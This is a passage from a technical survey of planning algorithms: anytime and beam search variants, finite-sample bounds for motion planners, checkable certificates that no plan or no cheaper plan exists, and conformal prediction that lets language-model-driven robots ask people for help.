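Thayer and Ruml compared three ways to proceed after the first search finds a plan. The planner can continue that search unchanged, restart from the beginning with a smaller *w*, or reuse earlier work as ARA* does. On eight benchmarks, reusing earlier work gave the best overall results, whichever bounded search they built it on.

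### Making beam search complete again

ARA* never discards a partial plan that might be needed, so its lists can fill the memory. Beam search avoids this by keeping only a fixed number of states per layer, but this makes it incomplete. Two older methods restore completeness and still find a first plan quickly.

Zhang (1998), in *Complete Anytime Beam Search*, runs a series of beam searches, each with a weaker pruning rule than the last. The series is complete because the final search prunes nothing it might need. But only that final search guarantees completeness, and it needs as much memory as the underlying method does without a beam. Zhou and Hansen (2005) point out in *Beam-Stack Search* that this memory requirement is modest for depth-first search but typically grows exponentially with depth for best-first or breadth-first search. Zhang's experiments all used depth-first search.

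Zhou and Hansen's method keeps the beam narrow throughout and returns later to the states it dropped. For each layer, it records the range of *f*-values allowed in the next layer. Suppose the beam holds two states, a layer has four successors with *f*-values of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the search is for plans that cost less than 20.

1. The search keeps the successors at 5 and 6, drops the others, and records the range from 0 up to (but excluding) 7.
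2. It continues downward from the two it kept. Suppose both lead to dead ends.
3. It returns to the layer, changes the range to "from 7 up to 20", and expands the same states again. This time it keeps the successors at 7 and 8.
4. When no layer has a range left to try, the search has covered every plan that could cost less than its best one, so that plan is optimal.

Like the proof for Speed*, this one assumes a minimum action cost and finitely many successors per state. Memory grows only with the beam width times the depth of the search, but expanding the same states repeatedly makes the search slower. Zhou and Hansen measured this slowdown by giving their planner only part of the memory that a search without backtracking needs. The table gives the number of states it expanded on four of their eight problems, with a dash where it had not proved optimality after 24 hours.

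| Problem | Full memory | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 258,098 | 478,797 | 593,377 | 991,460 |
| Logistics | 301,173 | 734,170 | 1,608,139 | 12,789,413 |
| Elevators | 3,975,419 | 223,579,495 | – | – |
| Robot with grippers | 2,124,172 | – | – | – |

The gripper problem is affected most because many paths lead to the same states, and a narrow beam search doesn't keep a record of the states it has visited. Storing old layers on disk let the planner solve it in under two hours with half the memory.

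Beam-stack search restores completeness and optimality, but it may still never reach a safe plan. Each time it finds a plan, it prunes anything with an *f*-value at or above that plan's cost. For example, once it finds route A at a cost of 4, it won't return to D, whose *f*-value is 12.

### When a wider beam does worse

Using spare time to rerun beam search with a wider beam can produce a costlier plan. In *Beam Search*, Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022) tested every width from 30 to 1,000 on 100 sliding-tile puzzles. On average, 30 percent of the widths gave a costlier solution than the next smaller width.

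In an example from Lemons and colleagues, a beam of width one follows a single branch down to a low-cost solution. A beam of width two also keeps a second state, whose two successors look better than they are. These successors fill both places in the next layer, so the search drops the branch that led to the low-cost solution. Lemons and colleagues call such successors "cuckoo nodes".

Their remedy, monobeam, fills the places in each level of the beam one at a time. The first place goes to the best successor of the first state in the level above. The second goes to the best state among the remaining successors and those of the second state above, and so on. No place depends on a later one, so widening the beam doesn't change the existing places. Monobeam also continues past its first solution until nothing in the beam could lead to a lower-cost one. Lemons and colleagues prove that, with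 an admissible heuristic, a beam one place wider never returns a higher-cost solution.

This construction affects which partial plans the search keeps, as well as solution cost. In the basic version, a wider monobeam keeps every partial plan that a narrower one keeps, down to the depth where either stops. Widening an ordinary beam can lose plans that the narrower beam would have found. The version that Lemons and colleagues tested weakens this property because it also drops any state that can't lead to a solution cheaper than the best found so far.

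At small widths, monobeam often found longer solutions than ordinary beam search on puzzles where every move counts equally. If a place in the beam and all the places before it run out of successors, they stay empty for the rest of the search, which is a handicap in domains with dead ends. The theorem also assumes enough memory. In one setting, monobeam failed on two puzzles at a width of 30,000, partly because it ran out of memory.

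The newest beam-based planners, presented by Thomas and colleagues in 2026, add a cost bound. BSBS puts every state it generates on a list like that of A*, and lets a state into the beam only if its *f*-value is at most *w* times the lowest on the list. When the beam is empty, it starts a new one from the state with the lowest *f*-value. BSOR widens and deepens its search at the same time. If it finds a plan before it can prove the bound, it keeps searching until the lowest *f*-value among the states still waiting to be expanded is high enough. A variant, RRR, uses every other expansion to raise that value.

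Thomas and colleagues prove that all three are complete and keep to the bound, assuming finitely many states, positive costs and an admissible heuristic. In the printed proof for BSBS, they mistakenly place *w* times the lowest *f*-value below the optimal cost, but the standard argument for focal search fixes this. These planners lose beam search's low memory use because they store the states that an ordinary beam would discard.

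On 100 sliding-tile puzzles, RRR was fastest for bounds below about 1.6, although weighted A* was still best for bounds very close to 1. BSOR was fastest between 1.6 and 2, and BSBS above that. Thomas and colleagues have not yet tested domains with dead ends, where beam searches have the most trouble.

BSBS returns only plans that already satisfy the bound, so it returns nothing if it is interrupted before finding one. BSOR reports each plan as it finds it, so an interrupted run can leave a usable plan whose bound is still unproven.

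### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Besides probabilistic completeness, some motion planners that sample positions at random offer *asymptotic optimality*, meaning that the cost of the best path found converges to the minimum with probability one. Proofs of either property generally require that some path have clearance from obstacles. Karaman and Frazzoli proved asymptotic optimality for two widely used planners, PRM* and RRT*, in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011). As is typical of such results, one step of their proof shows that an event occurs "for all large *n*", where *n* is the number of samples, without specifying how large *n* must be.

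A search stopped at a deadline has drawn a finite number of samples, *n*. In the earlier doorway example, 1,000 samples had a 37 percent chance of missing an opening that took up a thousandth of the map. For an opening that takes up a millionth, the chance is 99.9 percent. The planner is probabilistically complete in both buildings, so a user can't tell the two cases apart from that property alone. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that both properties "provide no finite-sample guarantee".

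A failure probability at a deadline requires an assumption about how narrow the passages are. Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP*, prove such a bound for a planner that samples random collision-free positions and connects those within a fixed distance of each other. Say that a path has clearance 2α if the robot could stray up to that distance from it without hitting anything. Let *d* be the number of dimensions, *p* the share of the free space that a ball of radius α fills, and γ the acceptable probability of failure. If a path with clearance 2α exists and the planner connects positions up to 4α apart, it finds a path with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

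*n* ≥ max{ (4/*p*) log₂(2/γ), (8*d*/*p*) log₂(13/*p*) }.

If every point of the free space lies within α of some sample, the connected samples must contain a path whenever one with clearance 2α exists. A result from learning theory gives a number of random samples that makes such a covering likely.

For a robot on 100 square metres of free floor, with a clearance of 1 metre (so α is 0.5) and γ = 1 percent, *p* is about 0.0079 and the formula gives roughly 21,800 samples. Halving the clearance raises this to about 103,000. The number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the bound soon becomes impractical for arms with many joints.

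The bound is also very conservative. In the floor example, the second term determines the number of samples, so the same 21,800 would be enough for a failure probability of one in a trillion. Shaw and colleagues therefore compute a tighter number directly from an intermediate step of the proof. Even that number was two to three orders of magnitude larger than the planner needed on two-dimensional problems, and the gap was wider in higher dimensions.

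If the planner has taken as many samples as the bound requires and found nothing, then either no path with a clearance of 1 metre exists, or an event with a probability of at most 1 percent has occurred. A narrower path may still exist. If the planner does find a path, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the widest or safest one.

Choosing the samples systematically removes chance. *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets* (2019) gives a four-dimensional case where 20,000 such samples guarantee a path and about 200,000 guarantee one within a factor of two of the best. Guaranteeing a solution to a maze with a clearance of only 0.005 requires at least 9.2 billion samples.

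Some robots can't travel directly between any two sampled positions, so their planners sample steering commands and simulate where these lead. In *Dispersive Forward Tree Search for Optimal Control*, Deshpande and How (2026) give what they present as the first guarantee for such planners with a finite number of samples. For a large class of vehicles, including quadrotors and cars with trailers, it bounds how much the cost of the planned motion can exceed that of the best smooth motion that keeps a margin from obstacles and from the vehicle's control limits. This bound shrinks as the search tree grows.

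They also prove that the tree must grow exponentially with the length of the planning period to contain a close match for *every* motion in this class, whatever its cost. If the planner may drop motions that others dominate on cost, polynomial growth is enough to keep a motion near the optimum. The smaller tree may contain nothing close to a safe motion that costs more, so a designer who wants to retain such motions has to include harm in the cost or use the larger tree.

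### Interrupted or exhausted

When a planner runs out of time without a plan, it may not have finished searching, or it may have established that no plan exists. *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. SCOPE guides a drone through unmapped buildings and lets it enter only space that its sensor has already seen to be free. If the way ahead is unseen, the planner looks for a viewpoint, reachable through known free space, from which the drone can inspect the unseen space.

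In each round of planning, SCOPE may return a *certified action*, whose path stays within the inspected space, or return *FAIL* after exhausting the relevant searches. If the time budget runs out first, the round ends in what Yuan and colleagues call an *incomplete planning tick*, which proves nothing. Assuming the sensor makes no errors, a FAIL for the whole task proves that no finite sequence of the planner's moves and observations reaches the goal, given the current map. This proof covers only the viewpoints and connections that SCOPE can generate on its grid.

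The distinction also matters inside the planner, because SCOPE records the viewpoints it has rejected and does not try them again. If it treated a timeout as a rejection, it could permanently exclude a viewpoint it needed, and a later FAIL would be false. SCOPE clears these records whenever a relevant part of the map changes, because each rejection depends on the map at that moment.

SCOPE reached the goal in all 100 simulated tasks, so the experiments never tested whether a final FAIL is reliable. They do show that a planner can fail even when a route exists. On 20 tasks where the drone had to climb through a 1.5-metre opening, another planner that also kept to observed space reached the goal only once, while SCOPE succeeded every time. Logging "no route exists" would have been wrong for all 19 of the other planner's failures.

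For the delivery robot, such an entry could lead to harm. Suppose the operator only allows routes with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and the search runs out of time before it completes route D. If the log entry is "no acceptable route", the operator may conclude that the limit is too strict, relax it to 1 in 100 and send the robot down route A. If the entry is "interrupted after two seconds", the obvious response is to allow more time.

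The log therefore has to record whether the search was interrupted or exhausted, and which version of the map it used. A beam search that runs out of states needs a separate entry because, although it stopped by itself, the states it discarded may still lead to a plan.

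## Can anyone prove that the missing plans do not matter?

A plan needs no separate certificate of validity, because a checker only has to replay it. Planning researchers routinely do this with validators such as VAL, and the check is the same whether the plan came from a complete search, a beam search or a language model.

"No plan exists" and "no cheaper plan exists" are harder to check because they concern every possible sequence of actions. A planner that has exhausted its search can still be wrong, either because its pruning lost a plan or because its code has a bug. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks, held in 2016, had no tool for checking such claims. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) recounts that the organisers instead tried to discourage guessing with a rule that disqualified a planner from a whole group of tasks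 if it wrongly called one of them unsolvable.

A *certifying algorithm* outputs a certificate with every answer, which a checker uses to verify that answer. Users still have to trust the checker, but it can be a small program. This approach suits incomplete planners well because the checker works from the full task, including the parts that the planner pruned.

### A set of states with no way out

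The certificate that Eriksson and colleagues propose for an unsolvable task is a set of states with three properties:

1. The set contains the initial state.
2. The set contains no goal state.
3. Any action that is applicable in a state of the set leads to a state that is also in the set.

Every sequence of actions then starts inside the set and stays there, so it never reaches a goal. Conversely, if a task has no plan, the set of all states reachable from the start has these three properties. A certificate therefore exists exactly when the task is unsolvable.

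Suppose a robot has to get into a locked storeroom, and the only key is inside. It starts in the hall without the key. It can move between the hall and the office, enter the storeroom from the hall if it has the key, leave the storeroom, and pick up the key if it is in the storeroom. The certificate is the set of all states in which the robot is outside the storeroom and has no key. This set contains the initial state and no goal state. Moving between the hall and the office keeps the robot outside and without the key. The other three actions are impossible in these states, because entering requires the key, and both leaving and picking up the key require being in the storeroom. No action leads out of the set, so the robot can't get into the storeroom.

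The certificate describes the states collectively instead of listing them one by one. If the building also had 20 lamps that the robot could switch on and off, the robot could reach over two million states, but the description "outside the storeroom, without the key" would still work. It also covers impossible states, such as the robot being in two rooms at once, but this is harmless as long as the three properties hold. Eriksson and colleagues write such descriptions as logical formulas and prove that, for several types of formula, the checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the task and the certificate.

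Now suppose a spare key hangs in the office. The task includes an action for taking it, but the planner's pruning always discards that action. The planner exhausts its search, reports that no plan exists, and outputs the same certificate as before. The checker goes through all the actions in the task, including those the planner discarded. It finds that taking the spare key leads to a state outside the set, so it rejects the certificate. No other set would pass either, because a plan exists.

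### Adding cost to the states

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend this idea to cost. Their *lower-bound certificate* proves that no plan costs less than some number *B*. It describes a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it, and it includes proofs of three lemmas:

- **Initial state lemma:** the set contains the initial state with cost 0.
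- **Inductivity lemma:** if a pair is in the set and an applicable action keeps the total cost below *B*, the resulting pair is also in the set.
- **Goal lemma:** the set contains no goal state with a cost below *B*.

A plan with cost below *B* would start in the set and never leave it, so it would end in a pair that the goal lemma rules out.

Suppose each of the delivery robot's routes has one stop. The first legs of routes A, B, C and D cost 1, 2, 9 and 5, and the second legs cost 3, 8, 3 and 8. The planner has returned A, with a total cost of 4, and tries to prove that no route costs less. Let the set contain the start at any cost, each stop at any cost no lower than that of its first leg, and the destination at any cost of at least 4. All three lemmas hold for *B* = 4, because every complete route costs at least 4.

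If the planner had pruned A and returned B, it would need a certificate for *B* = 10. The initial state lemma requires the set to contain the start with cost 0. The inductivity lemma then requires it to contain A's stop with cost 1, and therefore the destination with cost 4. The goal lemma forbids that pair, so no certificate exists.

A* can write most of such a certificate while it searches. For each state it expands, it logs the state and the cost of reaching it. For each state still waiting on the list, the heuristic has to supply a proof that no plan through that state costs less than *B*. In the example, A* expands the start and A's stop, and the stops on the other three routes are still waiting with *f*-values of 10, 11 and 12. The checker does not accept these estimates without proof. Dold and colleagues show how to produce the proofs for two admissible heuristics. One looks up exact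 costs in a simplified task that keeps only some of the facts. The other assumes that actions never make facts false and that achieving several facts costs only as much as achieving the most expensive one.

The certificates consist of linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. An existing program, VeriPB, can check proofs in this language, which can easily express sums of costs. *B* is unknown until A* finds a plan, so the log contains placeholders that A* fills in at the end.

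Another way to prove that no lower-cost plan exists is to prove that a modified task is unsolvable. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, add a cost counter to the task and remove every action that would bring the total up to the optimal cost. If the plan was optimal, the new task has no plan, which an ordinary unsolvability certificate can prove. But the new task can be far harder. In their example, a planner has to turn on *n* lights with *n* switches. A* with a strong heuristic finds the optimal plan after *n* expansions, but needs 2ⁿ − 1 − *n* expansions to prove the modified task unsolvable with the same heuristic. With 20 lights, that is 1,048,555 expansions instead of 20. Mugdan and colleagues therefore also developed a proof system for reasoning directly about lower bounds.

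An error in the theory behind a certificate format could make every accepted certificate worthless. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, rebuilt the theory of Dold and colleagues in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle confirmed that a valid certificate for *B* implies that every plan costs at least *B*, and that a finished A* search with either of the two heuristics yields a valid certificate. Language models wrote much of the formal text, but this doesn't weaken the result because Isabelle checks every step. Traytel replaced one proof rule with a more general one, so the formalisation doesn't cover statements about the length of proofs, and therefore doesn't cover the claim that certificates take little computation to produce.

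### What the certificates cost

In *Certifying Planning Systems*, Eriksson (2019) measured the overhead for A* on 697 unsolvable tasks. For each task, the planner had 30 minutes and the checker had four hours, each with 3.5 gigabytes of memory. Eriksson tested sets like the one for the storeroom and also a stepwise proof, which rules out groups of states one at a time by showing that no plan can pass through them. The table gives results for two heuristics, *h*max and merge-and-shrink.

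| Certificate | Heuristic | Solved without certificate | Solved with certificate | Certificate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of states | *h*max | 225 | 175 | 146 |
| Set of states | Merge-and-shrink | 242 | 207 | 187 |
| Stepwise proof | *h*max | 225 | 172 | 156 |
| Stepwise proof | Merge-and-shrink | 242 | 212 | 198 |

With the first type of certificate, the planner solved 82 percent of the tasks it had solved before, and the checker finished checking the certificates for 87 percent of those. All the certificates it finished checking were valid. The certificates averaged about 530 megabytes, and the largest was over 8.5 gigabytes.

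These certificates describe each expanded state separately, so the checker essentially has to repeat the search. The planner also writes a file of hints for finding each successor. Without the hints, the checker finished on only 66 of the 175 certificates for *h*max. The stepwise proofs combine all expanded states into one set, and the checker often handled them about ten times faster.

The overhead was smallest for planners that spend a long time on each state. One planner uses each dead end to refine its heuristic until it can recognise the initial state as a dead end. It solved 388 tasks both with and without writing proofs, and the checker confirmed 387 of them. Its proofs only have to show that the initial state is a dead end, however many states the planner visited.

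There is less evidence on certificates for optimal plans. Dold and colleagues prove that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor with their two heuristics, but they report no running times. Mugdan and colleagues ran experiments in which all their certificates passed, and they describe the overhead of verification as noticeable but practically feasible.

### One program finds the plan, another proves the bound

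A lower-bound certificate applies to the task, however the plan was found. An incomplete planner can therefore search for a good plan quickly while a separate search certifies a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If the plan costs *R* and the certified bound is *B*, the plan costs at most *R*/*B* times the minimum.

The second program only has to prove that the plan's cost is within an acceptable factor of optimal. For a plan of cost 12 and a factor of 1.5, it must prove that no plan costs less than 8. A* can stop as soon as every waiting state has an *f*-value of at least 8, which may be long before it finds a plan of its own. The proof by Dold and colleagues then applies with *B* = 8. Even so, A* can need exponentially many expansions to reach that point, and the designer may have chosen an incomplete planner to avoid that work.

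The second program can also start from the first one's record. A planner that logs the lowest *f*-value it has pruned can compute a lower bound during the search, but the user has to trust the log. To make this bound checkable, the planner can store each state it prunes and the cost of reaching it. The certificate treats these states like those still on the list, so it must use the heuristic to prove that no plan through any of them costs less than *B*.

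Suppose the robot's planner has pruned A and D and returned C at a cost of 12, with B still on its list. To certify that no route has a lower cost, the second program would need a proof for each of the other three. The heuristic's proof is enough for D, whose *f*-value is 12. A and B have *f*-values of 3 and 10, so the program has to search them further. It then finds that A reaches the destination at a cost of 4, which means the proof fails but the operator gains a much better plan.

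The same division of labour works when a language model proposes the actions, as long as the task has a formal description. The checker takes the list of applicable actions from that description, so the language model's omissions don't affect it. Without such a description, the checker has no complete list of actions. If the only list of legal moves in the 24 Game comes from a successor generator that a language model wrote, and the generator misses ten moves, a checker that relies on it will miss the same ten.

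Some pruning methods are provably harmless but still lack efficient certificates. One is partial-order reduction, which avoids trying different orders of actions that don't affect each other. In *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, Helmert and Schindler write that it has not yet been certified efficiently and suggest that ideas from hardware verification might help.

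### LeanPlan

A planner can rely on a single proof about its heuristic instead of producing a certificate for every task. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write heuristics for entire domains, which are families of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. For each domain, the model had to prove in Lean 4 that its heuristic never overestimates.

To prove that the heuristic never overestimates a plan's cost, it is enough to show that it is zero at every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. If a plan from some state costs 10, its actions can lower the estimate by at most 10 in total. Since the estimate must end at zero, it is at most 10 at that state.

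In the domain Miconic, for example, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and every action costs 1. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger on board, and one for each floor the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and two passengers on floor 3 want to go to floor 5. The estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is also the true cost. Boarding or leaving lowers a passenger's count by one, and a move reaches at most one of the remaining floors, so no action lowers the estimate by more than 1.

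Working as an agent, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code, ran the planner on training tasks and revised its heuristic. A separate program then rebuilt everything and rejected any result that contained new axioms or placeholders for missing proofs. The agent produced an accepted heuristic for each of the thirteen domains, taking an average of about 70 minutes and $17 per domain.

LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 tasks from a 2023 planning competition, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Each planner had 300 seconds per task. On 270 tasks from three new domains, which the language model can't have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion 51. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten competition domains. But on competition tasks with more objects than any training task, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

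Much of LeanPlan's lead comes from one domain, Spanner, where it solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts and can pick up spanners on the way. Each spanner tightens only one nut. The heuristic prunes any state where the worker's spanners, plus those still within reach, are too few to tighten all the loose nuts. A language model wrote this pruning rule, and the proof guarantees that it never makes LeanPlan miss an optimal plan. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still led 209 tasks to 191.

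The proofs hold only for tasks that meet certain assumptions, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search, and it rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks. The checks also exposed an error in a competition training task, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.

LeanPlan certifies that a plan is optimal, but it doesn't certify dead ends or unsolvable tasks. Lean's natural numbers don't include infinity, so LeanPlan marks a dead end with 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. The proof shows only that no plan from that state costs less than 2⁴⁰. A plan that costs more would hardly be useful to anyone, but a proof of unsolvability has to exclude it. When LeanPlan runs out of states, it therefore reports only that it found no plan, not that none exists. After the 2022 bug report, Helmert wanted planners to make this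 distinction in their output.

### Proofs that no path exists

Robot arms and cars move through continuous space, where no finite list of actions is complete. A certificate can still be a set, in this case a region that contains the start but not the goal. If the robot would be in collision at every point of the region's boundary, it can't get out.

The certificate has to divide the boundary into pieces and show that each piece is blocked throughout, because checking only sampled points could miss a gap between them. To avoid collisions, a planner marks a grid cell as blocked if any part of it is unsafe, but to prove that no path exists, it may count a cell as blocked only if *every* position in the cell is unsafe. The first rule closed the 80-centimetre passage in the earlier grid example. Under the second rule, the passage stays open because the robot fits through the middle, so the planner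 can't produce a false proof. A FAIL answer from the drone planner SCOPE doesn't prove that no path exists, because it covers only the viewpoints and connections on the planner's grid.

The size of these proofs depends mainly on the number of dimensions. A boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it. If a certificate divides the range of each joint into 100 steps, a simple boundary takes about 100 pieces for an arm with two joints, a million for four joints and ten billion for six, which is common in industrial arms. Larger pieces can cover the inside of thick obstacles, so the real number may be lower, but narrow gaps require small pieces. By this estimate, the method is practical for a robot driving around a floor plan but quickly becomes impractical for arms as the number of joints grows.

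### No cheaper plan and no safer plan

A certificate about cost doesn't help the operator find a safer route. If the delivery robot's planner has pruned D, the only harmless route, and returned A, a certificate that no plan costs less than 4 is still valid, because D costs 13.

To get a proof about safety, the designer has to put safety into the task. Suppose the rule is that the robot must never cross the loading bay. The designer adds a fact, "rule kept", which is true at the start. Every action that crosses the loading bay makes it false, and no action makes it true again. The designer also adds this fact to the goal. Every plan for the new task then reaches the destination without breaking the rule, so an unsolvability certificate for that task proves that no safe plan exists. If a safe plan exists but the planner pruned it, no certificate will pass the check.

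A limit on the chance of harm can replace a limit on cost. If the risks of different steps are independent, the chance of avoiding harm on the whole route is the product of the chances for each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a step with a chance *p* of harm gets the cost −ln(1 − *p*). In millionths, rounded down to whole numbers, route A costs 10,050 and D costs 0. A certificate with *B* = 10,050 would prove that no route is safer than A, but no such certificate can exist while D is in the model. To prove that no route meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, the operator would need a certificate with *B* = 1,001. Such proofs require rounding down, because rounding up could push an acceptable route over the limit. To approve a route as safe, the operator would round up instead.

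LeanPlan can use only part of this. It could handle the "rule kept" fact and return the shortest plan that obeys the rule, but if it found no such plan, it couldn't certify that none exists. It also requires every action to have the same cost, which rules out the version with logarithms.

In hardware model checking, engineers use similar certificates to prove that a chip design can never reach an unsafe state. The unsafe states correspond to the goal states in planning, so a path to one is a bug. Helmert and Schindler show that any lower-bound certificate for a planning task can be converted in polynomial time into a certificate for a circuit. The main difference is that a planning certificate includes the proofs of its three lemmas, so the checker only has to follow them. The checker for a hardware certificate has to find those proofs again, which can take exponential time.

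In practice, the hardware checks usually took a fraction of the time the original verification took. The 2024 hardware model checking competition was the first to require certificates, and the checker found 21 of them invalid. The requirement doesn't seem to have discouraged participation, since significantly more participants took part than in earlier years.

A planner's designer can use the same approach by making harm the goal. An unsolvability certificate then proves that no sequence of actions in the model leads to harm, so the pruned plans don't matter for that harm because the planner has no harmful plan to return. No such certificate is possible for the delivery robot while routes A, B and C are open, but one could be if the operator closed all three.

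### What a certificate can't cover

A certificate applies only to the task that the checker receives, so if a language model shortened the task before planning, the checker needs the original. Any program that translates the task for the checker must also be correct. Mugdan and colleagues point out that no part of their certificate verifies the step that adds the cost counter, so a bug there would go unnoticed. LeanPlan's guarantee also relies on unproved components, including the program that reads the task description.

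The methods for planning tasks also assume that the planner knows the initial state completely and that every action has a single, predictable result. In the example with logarithms, the chances of harm are numbers attached to actions, and the certificate doesn't show that those numbers are right or that the risks are independent.

The model may be wrong even if the checker is correct. As Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, an inaccurate model can lead to plans that are unsafe in the real system. If the modeller forgot that an action can cause harm, the checker may accept a proof that no plan is harmful. If the modeller left out an action, the checker may accept a proof that no safe plan exists when one does. Suppose the spare key hangs in the office but the modeller left it out of the task. The set "outside the storeroom, without the key" then passes all three checks, and the robot stays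 outside a room it could have opened.

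## What can statistics say about plans the planner never proposed?

A checker can account for plans the planner missed only if it has a complete list of actions. Agents that search over a language model's proposals often have no such list, because their options are pieces of text, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and nobody can enumerate every text a model might produce. LeanPlan's machine-checked heuristics need a formal description of the task, which a spoken request to tidy the kitchen doesn't provide. The search also drops options with low scores. As Qian and colleagues point out, it never explores the plans that continue from a dropped option unless the model proposes that option again.

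A developer can still measure how often the planner's proposed plans included a good one on past tasks, and use that to estimate how often they will on similar future tasks.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record of past tasks to give a guarantee about new ones. It needs a model that gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1, and a set of calibration tasks for which someone has marked the right option.

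1. For each of the *N* calibration tasks, compute a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model nearly overlooked it.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*.
3. On a new task, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − *q*.

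The guarantee, known as coverage, is

P(the set contains the right option) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose the model's confidence in the right option on nine calibration tasks was 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.65, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.08. The scores are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.69 and 0.92. With ε = 20 percent, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth-smallest score, 0.69, and the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.31. If the model rates the options on a new task at 0.48, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.07, the set contains the first two.

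The proof relies only on the order of the scores. If the new task comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places, the score is at most 0.69, so the set contains the right option. This holds however inaccurate the model's confidences are, but the sets have to be larger when the model is poor.

Low miss rates require many calibration tasks. With nine tasks and ε = 5 percent, step 2 calls for a tenth score, which does not exist, so the system would have to keep every option. A miss rate of 5 percent needs at least 19 tasks, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999.

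The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration tasks. One time in a hundred, nine randomly chosen tasks give a threshold that keeps the right option on fewer than 46 percent of new tasks. Developers can correct for this by using more tasks and a stricter threshold. With 400 tasks, for example, a developer who wants to be 99 percent sure of at least 85 percent coverage must calibrate for about 89 percent.

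### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, decides whether the robot should act or ask a person for help. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, guessing could start a fire.

KnowNo first has the model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D. It then adds a fifth, "E) an option not listed here", and has the model choose among the five. The probability the model assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The probability of a full sentence would be a poor substitute because it depends heavily on the sentence's length. Conformal prediction then narrows the five options to a set. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to a person,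 who picks the right one or stops the robot if it isn't there.

Option E covers plans that the model never proposed. It is the correct answer when none of the four proposed steps is right, and if the set includes E, the person can supply the missing action when the robot asks. But if the model is confident in one of the four steps, the set may contain only that step, and the robot then acts without asking.

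In a task with several steps, each choice changes the situation the robot faces next, so the steps aren't independent samples. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks and scores each one by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If the confidences were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task scores 0.4. A single threshold then applies to every step of a new task.

The table gives results from two experiments with real robots: an arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly unknown preferences, and a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen. "Simple Set" adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. Ren and colleagues adjusted that level to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

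| Experiment | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | No help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans, but in the sorting experiment the robot asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials. In the kitchen it completed only 76 percent of tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly.

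Calibration compensated for a weaker language model when GPT-3.5 replaced the original. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of content. The share of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the planner asked for help on 86 percent of steps, up from 67 percent.

### Fixed lists of actions

KnowNo depends on the model's list containing a valid option often enough to be useful. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) measured how often it does when one model plans for a whole team. GPT-3.5 proposed four joint actions at each step. The list included a valid option at 95 percent of steps for one robot, 85 percent for two, 48 percent for three and 20 percent for ten. For three robots, longer lists barely helped. Lists of six, eight and ten options included a valid one at 52, 48 and 48 percent of steps.

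Their own planner, S-ATLAS, has the robots take turns choosing from a complete list of 28 decisions, such as going to the fridge or grabbing the apple, so the model doesn't write the options. Two robots need 56 confidence scores per step, whereas scoring every joint action would take 784 (28²). With a target of 90 percent, S-ATLAS produced correct plans in about 95 percent of missions and asked for help with 4.4 percent of decisions.

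More recent work has tried to reduce requests for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains a small language model for use with conformal prediction. The training penalises sets with more than one option only when they already contain the right one, so that the model learns to include the right option before it learns to narrow the set. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95 percent, the robot asked for help at 9.7 percent of steps, compared with 12.7 percent under ordinary training. The share of missions completed without any help rose from 41 to 50 percent.

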